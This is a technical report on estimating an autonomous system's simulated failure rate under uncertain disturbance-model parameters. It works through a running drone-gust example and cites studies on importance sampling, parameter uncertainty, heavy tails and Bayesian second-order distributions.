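# Estimating an agent's failure rate when the parameters of the disturbance model are uncertain

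## What a simulated failure rate takes as given

An autonomous agent's failure rate is the probability that it fails in a single run of its task, for example that a self-driving truck hits another vehicle while merging or that a drone loses its position in the wind. Engineers need to estimate this rate before they deploy the agent among people, but they can seldom do so from real operation, because serious failures are rare and waiting for them is dangerous. Instead, they run the agent in a simulator, subject it to random disturbances such as gusts, sensor noise or other drivers' manoeuvres, and count the runs that fail. They must decide beforehand how strong and how frequent these disturbances are, usually from limited data. An error in these values carries over into the estimated failure rate, and running more simulations does not remove it.

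### The failure rate as an integral

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the set-up that most of these studies share. An agent acts in an environment for an episode, which is one run from a starting state to an end state or a time limit. Randomness enters through disturbances, written x. The survey holds the agent and the environment fixed, so x determines everything that happens in the episode. A safety property specifies what must not occur, and the failure event is any violation of it. For example, the property might be that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The tester treats the agent as a black box and only needs to feed in x and see whether a failure follows.

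The disturbance model is the probability distribution from which the simulator draws x. It has the form p(x | θ), where θ stands for the disturbance parameters: a mean, a standard deviation, the chance that a neighbouring driver changes lane. Experts may supply these numbers, or engineers may fit them to recorded data. For a given θ, the conditional failure rate is

p(θ) = ∫ 1[x causes a failure] p(x | θ) dx.

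The bracket equals 1 if a disturbance causes a failure and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total probability of the disturbances that cause failure. The agent affects only the bracket, and the randomness of the world enters only through p(x | θ). An agent's failure rate can therefore differ at a windier site even if its software is unchanged.

A small example makes this concrete. A controller keeps a drone in place against the wind. Each episode brings one gust from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the controller fails when the gust exceeds 4 (the unit of wind speed does not matter). Here x is a single number, θ is σ, and the integral is the area under the bell curve to the right of 4:

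p(σ) = 1 − Φ(4/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 1 the answer is 0.0000317, or about 3.2 failures in 100,000 episodes.

Most real agents meet a disturbance at every step, so that x becomes a whole trajectory (x₁, …, x_T). Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, let each disturbance depend on the current state s_t, as when a sensor's noise grows with distance, and multiply the densities of the steps together. Where chance enters only through the disturbances, the density of a trajectory is

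p(x | θ) = p(x₁ | s₁, θ) · p(x₂ | s₂, θ) · … · p(x_T | s_T, θ).

The formula for the failure rate is the same, except that the integral now runs over every possible trajectory. With two noise values per step and 200 steps, it has 400 dimensions. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, worked with an integral of this sort when they tested how a commercial self-driving truck's planning software handles another vehicle cutting in ahead. Their x is the sequence of errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position, and their disturbance model is a zero-mean Gaussian whose standard deviation rises linearly with distance.

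### Sampling rare failures

Such an integral can't be worked out by hand, so it is estimated by simulation. Plain Monte Carlo runs N episodes with disturbances drawn from p(x | θ) and takes the fraction that fail. This is very slow when failures are rare. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) estimate that a relative error of ε requires roughly 1/(pε²) episodes, where p is the failure rate. Estimating the drone's rate of 3.2 in 100,000 to within about 10% therefore takes about 3 million episodes. Rates near one in a billion may take billions, as Delecki and colleagues note. Warner and colleagues simulated the truck 2,000 times, which took over 26 hours, and saw no collisions. At 95% confidence, that result rules out only failure rates above about 1.5 in 1,000.

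Importance sampling draws the disturbances from another distribution q that makes failures common, and multiplies each result by the likelihood ratio p(x | θ)/q(x), the density of the disturbance under the assumed model divided by its density under q. For the drone, q can be a Gaussian centred on 4 instead of 0. Half the simulated gusts then cause a failure, and each failing gust x counts as exp(8 − 4x) of a failure, which is about 0.0003 for a gust just over the limit. About 450 episodes give the same precision as 3.2 million episodes of plain simulation.

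The correction is essential because an uncorrected collision rate measures how well the search finds failures, not the system's failure rate. In the truck tests, one search method trained an adversary to choose the noise and produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 episodes; another learned to generate dangerous noise and produced them in 3.1%. Neither percentage is the truck's failure rate. But over a long episode the likelihood ratio is a product of one ratio per step, and the variance of the corrected estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions unless the tester chooses q well.

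Multilevel splitting reaches the rare event in stages. The tester simulates a batch of episodes, keeps those that came closest to failing, replaces the rest with copies of them, varies the copies at random, and repeats the procedure with a stricter threshold. The very small failure probability is then a product of larger ones, one for each stage. For the drone, with thresholds at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the factors are 0.159, 0.143, 0.0593 and 0.0235, which again multiply to 3.2 in 100,000. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applies a version that sets the thresholds during the run by discarding a fixed fraction of the batch at each stage.

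Both methods need a value of θ before the first episode runs, because the likelihood ratio contains p(x | θ) and the random variation of the copies in multilevel splitting must be consistent with p(x | θ). However precise the result is, it estimates p(θ) only for that value.

### Simulation error, unknown parameters and the wrong family

A simulated failure rate can be wrong for three reasons, which Zouaoui and Wilson (2001), in *Accounting for Input Model and Parameter Uncertainty in Simulation*, call stochastic, parameter and model uncertainty. Stochastic uncertainty is the simulation error that comes from running a finite number of episodes at fixed θ. It shrinks as the tester runs more episodes, and the usual confidence interval describes it. Parameter uncertainty is ignorance of θ. The gusts follow some distribution in the assumed family, but there are too few recorded gusts to tell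 which one.

The distribution family may also be wrong. Suppose the drone's gusts followed a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, scaled to the same standard deviation of 1. The failure rate would then be about 1.8 in 1,000, more than fifty times the Gaussian figure. An engineer with twenty recorded gusts would have little chance of telling the two distributions apart.

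Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, show how simulation error and ignorance of θ combine. Write θ̂ for the fitted parameters. The variance of the estimated failure rate is then a sum:

Var(estimate) = Var( E[estimate | θ̂] ) + E( Var[estimate | θ̂] ).

The last term is simulation error, averaged over the data sets that the engineers might have collected, and it goes to zero as they run more episodes. The term before it measures how much the fitted parameters, and therefore the failure rate, would vary across those data sets, and it does not depend on the number of episodes. Engineers who fit the model and run the evaluation as separate tasks commonly treat θ̂ as the true value. Their confidence interval then accounts only for simulation error and is too narrow.

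More computing can make the result more misleading. Henderson (2003), in *Input Model Uncertainty*, describes an experiment by Barton and Schruben on a queue with room for ten customers. As they lengthened their simulations, the confidence intervals narrowed around the simulated queue's waiting time, which differed from the true waiting time, so a shrinking share of the intervals contained the true value.

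This report assumes that the family of disturbance models contains the true one and that only its parameters θ are uncertain. Huang and colleagues state this assumption openly, and it is a strong one, as the Student t example suggests. Under it, an engineer can count on more data to bring the fitted θ closer to the true value. O'Kelly and colleagues, who learned their traffic model from recordings of highway driving, accept that an accident probability is meaningful only to the extent that one can estimate the distribution behind it.

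Warner and colleagues avoided estimating the distribution of real sensor noise, which is skewed and expensive to characterise. They instead took a Gaussian from a requirement on position accuracy and treated it as an upper bound, reasoning that a sensor that meets the requirement should do no worse on the road than in the simulator. This seems reasonable for finding failures. But the simulated failure rate would be an upper bound on the real one only if more noise always means more danger and the real noise has no heavier tail than the Gaussian. The skew gives some reason to doubt the second condition.

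### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation from episode to episode, such as changing gusts. It remains even when θ is known, and p(θ) already accounts for it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of θ, such as not knowing σ exactly, and more data could reduce it.

Henderson illustrates the contrast with two shops. At a bakery, the customer arrival rate changes from day to day, following a gamma distribution with known parameters. At a wine store, the rate is the same every day but the owner does not know it, and the same gamma distribution describes his uncertainty. Each owner wants to know how many staff will keep most customers' waits under a minute in the long run. The bakery simulation is routine. It draws a new arrival rate for each simulated day, averages over many days, and reports an ordinary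 confidence interval. The wine store's long-run share of short waits depends on one fixed rate, so it is not clear that an average over rates the shop will never experience answers the owner's question. Henderson found no general agreement on what to tell him.

Whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic depends on modelling choices. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, in *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. Even a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who knows the physical state of the coin, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out. Similarly, an engineer who added an upwind sensor to the drone's model would be able to measure part of the gust that the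 model had treated as chance. Some randomness may never be reducible, because the underlying physical theory contains it, but *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that this makes no difference to the calculations.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that the distinction is useful even though the modeller chooses where to draw it. Once the modeller has fixed a model, the distinction shows which uncertainties are worth spending money to reduce, and it helps the modeller notice when a shared unknown makes events dependent. The choice also determines what a failure rate refers to. A model that includes the upwind sensor has a separate rate for each wind reading, while a model without it has one rate for the site, averaged over all weather.

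Writers on simulation sometimes use the words differently. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020), for example, equates aleatory uncertainty with simulation error. Distinguishing the two is useful because enough computing removes simulation error but does not make the wind less variable.

### The plug-in estimate

Suppose an engineer needs a value of σ for the drone formula and has recorded 20 gusts whose squares add up to 20. For a Gaussian with mean zero, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average of the squares, so the fitted σ is 1. Substituting this into 1 − Φ(4/σ) gives the 3.2 failures in 100,000 found above. This is the plug-in estimate, the failure rate computed as if the fitted parameter were the true one.

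The figure of 3.2 in 100,000 contains no simulation error, because the formula is exact, and we may grant that the gusts are Gaussian. But twenty gusts give only a rough estimate of σ, and because failures lie in the far tail, a modest error in σ causes a much larger relative error in the failure rate. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) argues that with incomplete data a failure probability can at best be given as a set of values or a probability distribution, and that a single precise number hides what the analyst does not know. It adds that engineering calculations still often mix aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. If this is right, 3.2 in 100,000 is not yet a finding about the drone.

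## Why small parameter errors become large failure-rate errors

The drone's estimated failure rate of 3.2 in 100,000 is based on a standard deviation of 1, which an engineer fitted to 20 gusts. With so few gusts, the fitted value is typically off by about 16%. If the true value is 1.1, the failure rate is 13.8 in 100,000, about 4.4 times the plug-in estimate. If it is 0.9, the rate is 0.44 in 100,000, about a seventh of the estimate.

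### The elasticity of the failure rate

The elasticity of the failure rate is the percentage by which it changes when a parameter changes by 1%. With respect to σ it is

η(σ) = (σ / p(σ)) · dp/dσ.

For the drone, p(σ) = 1 − Φ(4/σ). Its derivative is dp/dσ = (4/σ²) · φ(4/σ), where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and so

η(σ) = (4/σ) · φ(4/σ) / (1 − Φ(4/σ)).

At σ = 1 the density φ(4) is 0.000134 and the tail area is 0.0000317. Their ratio is 4.23, and four times that is 16.9, so a 1% error in σ changes the failure rate by about 17%. This estimate uses the slope at σ = 1, so it holds only for small errors. For a 10% increase in σ it gives a failure rate 2.7 times as high, but the true factor is 4.4 because the curve bends upwards.

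Elasticity rises as failures become rarer. For a controller that fails when a gust exceeds k standard deviations, it is close to k² + 1 once k is large:

| Failure threshold (standard deviations) | Failure rate | Elasticity | Factor if the true σ is 10% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 in 100 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 in 1,000 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 in 100,000 | 16.9 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2.9 in 10 million | 25.9 | 9.6 |
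| 6 | 1 in a billion | 36.9 | 25 |

In *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities*, Merritt, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2021) found the same pattern with several parameters at once. Their failure event depends on a sum of five Gaussian variables, and they let the five means and five variances each vary independently by up to 10%. At the nominal values the probability is 3.7 in 100,000, close to the drone's. At the two extreme corners of the range it is 0.4 and 22 in 100,000, though most combinations give values well between these. When they raised the threshold, the spread of the probability grew relative to its mean. They argue that rare events behave this way in general, and support this with an upper bound on the relative spread. The bound becomes looser as the event becomes rarer, which allows the relative spread to grow but does not prove that it does.

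A real agent has no formula like the drone's, but a tester can still find the elasticity from simulated failures. A change in θ changes p(x | θ) and leaves the set of failing disturbances as it was, so only the density in the integral for p(θ) needs differentiating. The derivative of a density equals the density times the derivative of its logarithm, which statisticians call the score. After division by p(θ), the result is the identity from which Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, start:

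(1/p(θ)) · dp/dθ = average of ∂ log p(x | θ)/∂θ over the disturbances that cause failure.

For a zero-mean Gaussian gust with σ = 1, the score is x² − 1, which averages zero over all gusts. Among the gusts that cause failure, x² averages 17.9, so the score averages 16.9, which is the elasticity found above. The failure rate is sensitive to σ because these gusts are much stronger than ordinary ones.

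The tester can therefore also obtain the slope by averaging the scores of failures already simulated for p(θ). This reuse is slightly inefficient. *Optimal Importance Sampling Densities for Estimating Several Expectations at Once* (Beh and Morio, 2026) studied a curved failure region under two Gaussian disturbances. Samples drawn only for the probability needed 22% to 60% more model runs than samples drawn from the best distribution for both quantities, at equal accuracy. The extra runs matter little when each failure took a lot of computation to find.

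Another method works when the simulator returns both a number Y, such as the drone's distance from its post, and the derivative of Y with respect to the parameter. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) proves that the slope of the probability that Y exceeds a threshold is the density of Y at the threshold times the average derivative among runs where Y equals the threshold. For the drone, Y is the gust itself, written as σ times a standard normal variable. The density at the threshold of 4 is 0.000134 and the derivative there is 4. Dividing their product, 0.000535, by the failure rate again gives 16.9. A tester who treats the agent as a black box usually doesn't have the derivative of Y.

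Dupuis and colleagues also bound the sensitivity without simulating any failures. The usual Cramér-Rao bound uses only the variance of the score, and it grows like 1/√p, so for the drone it permits an elasticity as high as 251. Their own upper bound uses the whole distribution of the score. It is the smallest value, over all α > 0, of

(H(α) + M)/α, where H(α) = log E[exp(α · score)] and M = −log p.

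For Gaussian gusts with σ = 1, the derivative of the log failure probability with respect to σ is at most about 24 and at least −1. These bounds hold for every failure event with a probability of at least 3.2 in 100,000, whatever its shape. An engineer can use them to set aside parameters that cannot change the failure rate much before searching for failures.

### How many observations a failure rate needs

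The delta method turns elasticity into a sample size. It replaces the curve p(θ) by its tangent at the fitted value, so that, for one parameter,

Var(p(θ̂)) ≈ (dp/dθ)² · Var(θ̂).

In relative terms, the standard error of the failure rate is the elasticity times the relative standard error of the parameter. For zero-mean Gaussian gusts, the average of n squared gusts has a relative standard error of √(2/n). Taking the square root to get σ̂ halves this to 1/√(2n). The relative standard error of the failure rate is therefore about

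η/√(2n).

Setting this equal to 0.1 with η = 16.9 gives n = 16.9²/0.02, or about 14,000 gusts. The gusts must be independent, so successive readings from one storm do not count in full.

This is a large sample for estimating one parameter, but measuring the failure rate directly to within 10% would take about 3.2 million recorded gusts. The required sample also grows slowly as failures become rarer. At a threshold of 6 standard deviations, where failures are some 30,000 times rarer, the formula gives about 68,000 gusts, less than five times as many. The sample can be this small only because the model assumes that gusts are Gaussian, which lets ordinary gusts determine the probability of gusts that nobody has recorded.

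With the 20 gusts actually recorded, the delta method fails because it gives a relative standard error of 267%, so an interval of one standard error either side of 3.2 in 100,000 extends below zero. Moving σ by one standard error, to 0.84 or 1.16, gives failure rates of 0.10 and 28 in 100,000. Applying the delta method to the logarithm of the rate avoids negative values, but its interval, from 0.22 to 46 in 100,000, is well above those rates at both ends.

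*Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* also warns against linear approximations when the output is strongly curved and data are modest. It tests a network of four queues with 13 parameters using the bootstrap, which resamples the recorded data with replacement and refits the parameters to each new data set. With 50 observations of each random input, an average of 44% of the refitted parameter sets described a network whose queues would grow without limit, which a linear approximation at the fitted values cannot represent. The share fell to 2.3% with 500 observations and zero with 5,000.

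The sample-size formula also does not apply when an expert chooses the parameter. Warner and colleagues, for example, took their truck's sensor noise from a requirement on position accuracy, so there is no n to put into the formula. The elasticity still applies, so an engineer can calculate how much the failure rate would change if the chosen value were 10% too low.

### Data error and simulation error

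When both the recorded data and the simulation runs are plentiful, the data part and the simulation part of the variance each have a simple form. For the drone with plain Monte Carlo, the squared relative error is about

η²/(2n) + 1/(N·p),

where n is the number of recorded gusts and N the number of simulated episodes. Only the term 1/(N·p) shrinks with more runs.

With 2,000 recorded gusts and 3.2 million episodes, the data error is 27% and the simulation error is 10%, which combine to 29%. Running a hundred times as many episodes would reduce the total only to 27%. Recording four times as many gusts, with the original number of episodes, would reduce it to 17%. Importance sampling does not reduce the data error, since it only lowers the number of episodes needed to reach a given simulation error.

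Agents usually face several kinds of disturbance, measured separately. *Subsampling to Enhance Efficiency in Input Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) expresses the variance due to limited data as a sum with one term per disturbance, where each term is a constant divided by the number of observations of that disturbance. A long wind record therefore cannot make up for a short record of sensor errors if both affect the failure rate. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation* (2019) derives a similar split between data and simulation variance without assuming a parametric family, so the split does not depend on the disturbances being Gaussian.

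Confidence intervals are too narrow if they leave out the data error, as Barton and Schruben's queue showed, or the simulation error. In the four-queue network of *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*, one set of intervals included the data error but left out the error in a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of simulation runs. As the recorded data grew, these intervals narrowed and contained the true value less often. Intervals that included both errors contained it at close to the nominal 95% rate, or slightly more often. The same work estimates the ratio of the data error to the total error. If the ratio is close to 1, further simulation is hardly worth running.

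### A driving controller tested on 63 hours of data

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, measured both errors for an adaptive cruise controller, a system that adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe gap to the vehicle in front. Their data came from 20 experienced drivers, who each drove a 50 km route of urban roads, rural roads and highways six times in a car that recorded the surrounding traffic with radar and cameras. From the resulting 63 hours they extracted three types of scenario: a leading vehicle that brakes, a vehicle that cuts in ahead, and a slower vehicle that the car approaches from behind. Two or three numbers describe each scenario, such as the initial speed, the drop in speed and the average deceleration of a braking vehicle.

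They fitted a probability density to these numbers by kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian bump on every recorded scenario and adds the bumps together. Their disturbance model therefore has no short list of parameters, and the recorded scenarios take the place of θ. They simulated 10,000 scenarios from this density, built a sampling distribution around the 200 most dangerous (those with the shortest time to collision), and used it for 10,000 importance-sampling runs.

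To estimate the data error, they drew 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the recorded scenarios, refitted the density to each, and reweighted the existing runs instead of simulating again. For the simulation error, they used the standard importance-sampling formula. They assumed the two errors were independent and added their variances. Both errors in the table are standard deviations.

| | Leading vehicle brakes | Vehicle cuts in | Slower vehicle ahead |
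|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios recorded | 1,300 | 297 | 291 |
| Scenarios per hour of driving | 20.6 | 4.71 | 4.62 |
| Crash probability per scenario | 0.00732 | 0.00188 | 0.00920 |
| Data error | 0.00152 | 0.00138 | 0.00505 |
| Simulation error | 0.000133 | 0.0000904 | 0.000133 |
| Crashes per hour | 0.151 | 0.00885 | 0.0425 |
| Uncertainty in crashes per hour | 0.0326 | 0.00664 | 0.0236 |

The data error was 11 times the simulation error for the braking vehicle, 15 times for the cut-in and 38 times for the slower vehicle. Even with as few as 625 importance-sampling runs, the simulation error was well below the data error. Removing the simulation error would have reduced the combined error in the braking case by less than half a per cent.

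The data error is 21% of the crash probability for the braking vehicle, 73% for the cut-in and 55% for the slower vehicle. De Gelder and Op den Camp attribute the smaller relative error for braking to its larger number of recordings. The number of recordings cannot explain the difference between the other two cases, because it is almost the same for both. The cut-in has a much lower crash probability than the slower vehicle, so its larger relative error is consistent with elasticity rising as failures become rarer. But the two cases also differ in the shape of the failure region and the number of variables, so the comparison is only suggestive.

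The number of crashes per hour is the crash probability multiplied by how often the scenario occurs. Both are uncertain, but uncertainty about the crash probability accounts for 93% to 98% of the variance in crashes per hour.

Slightly less than 37 hours into the recordings, a car travelling at 27.9 metres per second (about 100 km/h) was closing on a vehicle travelling at 11.5 metres per second (about 41 km/h). This single scenario raised the fitted density in the tail, where most crashes occur, so the estimated risk for slower vehicles rose to a small peak. Its influence faded as the recordings accumulated.

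The estimated crash probability also fell as the data set grew. One explanation from de Gelder and Op den Camp is that small data sets need wider bumps, which spread more probability into the tails. Every bootstrap resample is smoothed in a similar way, so the bootstrap's standard deviation probably leaves out most of this bias.

The two engineers are frank about the limits of the case study. They say that 63 hours is far too little for a full assessment, and they chose a simplified controller whose 0.151 crashes per hour, with no human intervening, would probably be unacceptable. They found signs that slower-vehicle encounters in successive hours were correlated, which makes the uncertainty of that occurrence rate less reliable. Their method also leaves out several sources of error:

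- inaccurate recordings or simulations;
- the reduction of a traffic scene to two or three numbers;
- driving conditions that differ from those in the data;
- types of scenario that never appeared in the recordings.

They expect an acceptable system to cause at most about one death in 10 million hours, and they expect an assessment at that level to need orders of magnitude more data. The ratio of data error to simulation error is therefore more informative than the crash rates, but it comes from a single controller on a single route and may differ elsewhere.

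### Missing tails and the one big jump

A single fast approach could change the estimate because recorded data contain so little of the tail. How much a missing tail matters depends on how disturbances combine to cause a failure. In *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang, Lam and Liu (2024) analysed the case in which n independent disturbances from the same distribution add up, and a failure occurs when the sum exceeds a high threshold. A rough example is a drone that gusts gradually push off its post. They asked what happens if the simulator never draws a disturbance larger than some limit u. An engineer who simulates by drawing from the recorded values has such a limit, because no draw can exceed the largest recording.

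The answer depends on how fast the tail falls. A heavy tail, such as one that falls like a power of x, produces extreme values far more often than a light tail, such as a Gaussian or exponential one. With heavy tails, a large sum almost always comes from one enormous disturbance while the others stay ordinary, which probabilists call "one big jump". If u is too small to allow that jump, the simulated failure rate falls to a small fraction of its value. With light tails, a large sum comes from many disturbances that are each somewhat larger than usual, and these lie well within the range of the data.

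For example, an agent might fail when the sum of ten independent disturbances exceeds a threshold, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If the disturbances are standard Gaussian, the threshold is 13.5, an average of 1.35 each, and about one recorded disturbance in eleven exceeds 1.35. If they follow a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the typical failure contains a single disturbance of about 40, and only about one recorded disturbance in a million is that large.

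Huang, Lam and Liu used this reasoning to derive rough data requirements. For heavy-tailed disturbances, the number of recordings must exceed n/p, where n is the number of disturbances per episode and p is the failure rate. With ten disturbances and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, that is more than a million recordings. For exponential disturbances in the same setting, their formula gives about 330. They caution that the derivations are not fully rigorous, but their experiments fit the pattern. With 100,000 recordings in this setting, estimates for light-tailed disturbances were mostly within 50% of the truth, while estimates for heavy-tailed ones were far too low. With a million recordings, the heavy-tailed estimates were only about as accurate as the light-tailed ones were with a thousand.

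Disturbances without a power-law tail can also cause this problem. Log-normal disturbances gave worse underestimates than a Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, although the t distribution has the heavier tail in the limit.

Bootstrap intervals revealed the problem when the disturbances had light tails, but not reliably when they had heavy tails. With Gaussian disturbances and a failure rate near 1 in 100,000, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate more than 90% of the time, even with only 100 recordings. With so few recordings, the intervals were up to about 10,000 times as wide as the failure rate, which correctly showed that the estimate was worthless. With t-distributed disturbances (four degrees of freedom), the intervals contained the true rate far too rarely until there were about 10 million recordings. Resampling cannot produce a jump that the recordings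 do not contain, so the intervals were narrow around an estimate that was much too low.

Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for extreme values, to the largest recordings improved coverage, but coverage still depended on how much of the data counted as tail. With a maximum-likelihood fit to the largest 5%, only 27% of the intervals contained the true rate at 100,000 recordings, and none did at a million. The largest 5% of values from a t distribution do not exactly follow a Pareto distribution, so the intervals narrowed around the wrong value as the number of recordings grew. A fit to the largest 0.5% reached 97% coverage at a million recordings. An engineer with real data does not know the true rate, so they cannot check which choice has worked.

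Huang, Lam and Liu therefore recommend first checking whether the data look heavy-tailed. They tested two estimators of tail heaviness. The moment estimator classified the distributions more reliably, but neither could measure how severe the problem was. If the data look heavy-tailed, engineers should collect well over n/p recordings or allow for a substantial underestimate when making decisions.

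The reassuring result for light tails applies to sums, but many agents do not fail by accumulation. The drone in the running example fails on a single gust above 4, so every failure is one big jump, even though the gusts are Gaussian. Simulating directly from the 20 recorded gusts would give a failure rate of zero, because their squares add up to 20 and a gust above 4 would leave less than 4 for the squares of the other nineteen.

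## Putting a probability distribution on the unknown parameters

An engineer who has only 20 recorded gusts can describe their ignorance of σ by giving σ a probability distribution. Each value of σ has its own conditional failure rate p(σ), so a distribution over σ gives a distribution over the failure rate. Both are second-order distributions, because they assign probabilities to the possible values of a probability. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) uses the same construction for structures, treating the failure probability as a random quantity that varies only because the analyst lacks knowledge.

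### Probability of frequency

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave this idea its usual form in risk analysis and called it "probability of frequency". They wanted separate names for two things that people call probability. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and is a definite number, while a probability measures a state of knowledge. To fix the scale of probability, they imagine a person drawing blindfolded from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Probability 0.632 means the degree of confidence that person would have in drawing a number of 632 or lower, and it means the same in other cases, such as a horse race.

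If a coin's bias is unknown, a single probability is enough to predict whether the next toss will be heads. Predicting what fraction of 10,000 tosses will be heads requires a probability distribution over the possible fractions. The mean of that distribution is the single probability, but different distributions can have the same mean.

Kaplan and Garrick made the distinction because, whenever analysts presented a curve of accident frequencies, someone asked how confident they were in it. A review committee had criticised a large 1975 study of reactor safety on this point. Kaplan and Garrick therefore drew a family of curves, each labelled with a percentile. For any level of damage, the analyst is 90% confident that damage at least that severe occurs no more often than the 90% curve shows. In *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), Kaplan still considered this format more general and more useful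 than a frequency or a probability alone.

For the drone, the frequency p(σ) is the fraction of episodes that would fail in an extremely long run at the site. The probability describes what the engineer knows about that fraction after recording 20 gusts.

### From 20 gusts to a distribution over the failure rate

Bayes' theorem turns the recorded gusts into a posterior. The engineer chooses a prior, a distribution that describes σ before any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability density of the recorded gusts at each value of σ. A common prior for a standard deviation is proportional to 1/σ. It gives the range from 0.5 to 1 the same weight as the range from 1 to 2, so the result does not depend on the unit of wind speed. Because the squares of the 20 gusts add up to 20, the posterior density is

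prior × likelihood ∝ (1/σ) · σ⁻²⁰ exp(−10/σ²) = σ⁻²¹ exp(−10/σ²).

This is the density of σ if σ² equals 20 divided by a chi-squared variable with 20 degrees of freedom, which is the sum of the squares of 20 independent standard normal variables. The chi-squared variable has a 5% chance of falling below 10.9 and a 5% chance of exceeding 31.4, so a 90% interval for σ runs from √(20/31.4) = 0.80 to √(20/10.9) = 1.36.

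The failure rate rises with σ, so the ends of this interval for σ determine the ends of the interval for the rate. The drone's failure rate has a median of 4.2 in 100,000 and lies between 2.7 in 10 million and 1.6 in 1,000 with 90% probability. The upper end of the interval is 1.7 times the lower end for σ, but about 6,000 times the lower end for the failure rate. The posterior also gives a probability of 37% that the rate exceeds 1 in 10,000, which the plug-in estimate cannot provide.

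Statisticians who reject priors can accept the interval for σ, because it is also the classical 90% confidence interval. If the engineer collected many sets of 20 gusts and calculated the interval each time, 90% of the intervals would contain the true σ, whatever its value. The engineer can say that the true value lies in this particular interval with probability 90% only under the Bayesian interpretation.

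### Other sources for the distribution

The drone's posterior has a simple formula, and so do posteriors from conjugate priors, which belong to the same family as the posteriors they produce. Updating such a prior amounts to adding counts. For a disturbance with several categories, such as a neighbouring driver who keeps the lane, changes lane or brakes hard, the usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution. It has an expected probability t_j for each category and a weight s, measured in observations. After N observations, n_j of them in category j, the expected probability of that category is

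(n_j + s·t_j) / (N + s).

*A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) uses this formula and a similar one for the rate of events over time, in which the prior's weight is a length of time.

The bootstrap, which de Gelder and Op den Camp applied to their driving data, also produces a spread of failure rates. In a parametric version, the drone's engineer would draw 20 new gusts from the fitted Gaussian, refit σ, compute the failure rate and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results would run from 2.8 in 100 million to 7.1 in 10,000, with a median of 2.4 in 100,000. All three figures are lower than the posterior's, because the bootstrap describes how estimates would scatter if the true σ were 1, while the posterior describes how probable each σ is given the recorded gusts. An engineer who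 treated the bootstrap spread as a posterior would put a 5% probability on rates above 7.1 in 10,000, instead of the posterior's 11%. With plenty of data, the two spreads are nearly the same.

Engineers may also have records from other sites, which call for a hierarchical model. Kaplan and Garrick outline one for the frequency of turbine trips at a particular power plant. They combine general engineering knowledge with the records of similar plants to obtain a "population variability curve", which describes how the frequency differs from plant to plant. They then use this curve as the prior for the particular plant and update it with that plant's record.

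For the drone, such a curve would describe how σ varies between sites. It would keep its width even if the engineer knew every site's σ exactly, because the sites differ. The posterior for one site, by contrast, narrows as the engineer records more gusts there. If the engineer pooled the gusts from all sites and fitted a single σ, the posterior would be narrow but centered on an average value that perhaps no site has. For a fleet that flies at randomly chosen sites, the differences between sites are part of the chance variation, like the daily arrival rates in Henderson's bakery, whereas for a drone at one unfamiliar site, the curve describes the engineer's uncertainty about that site's σ.

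When there are few records of any kind, engineers ask experts. *Second Order Probabilities for Uncertain and Conflicting Evidence* treats experts' stated probabilities as noisy measurements, and the noise produces a second-order distribution. The method also accepts vague statements, such as that a probability lies in a given range in 90% of cases, and weights each statement by its precision. The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so the method approximates it by random sampling.

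### How far the prior moves the result

In *Uncertainty Modelling for Engineers*, Sadeghi (2021) warns that the prior gets undue weight when data are scarce, and suggests checking how much the predictions depend on it. The table shows this check for the drone. The first two priors are meant to express ignorance. For the last two, the engineer takes an expert's guess at σ and adds five imaginary gusts of that size to the data, so the guess counts as much as five recorded gusts. All figures are failures per 100,000 episodes.

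| Prior | 5% point | Median | 95% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/σ | 0.027 | 4.2 | 160 |
| Every value of σ² equally likely | 0.077 | 9.8 | 310 |
| Expert guess of 0.7, worth five gusts | 0.011 | 1.6 | 63 |
| Expert guess of 1.5, worth five gusts | 0.57 | 21 | 310 |

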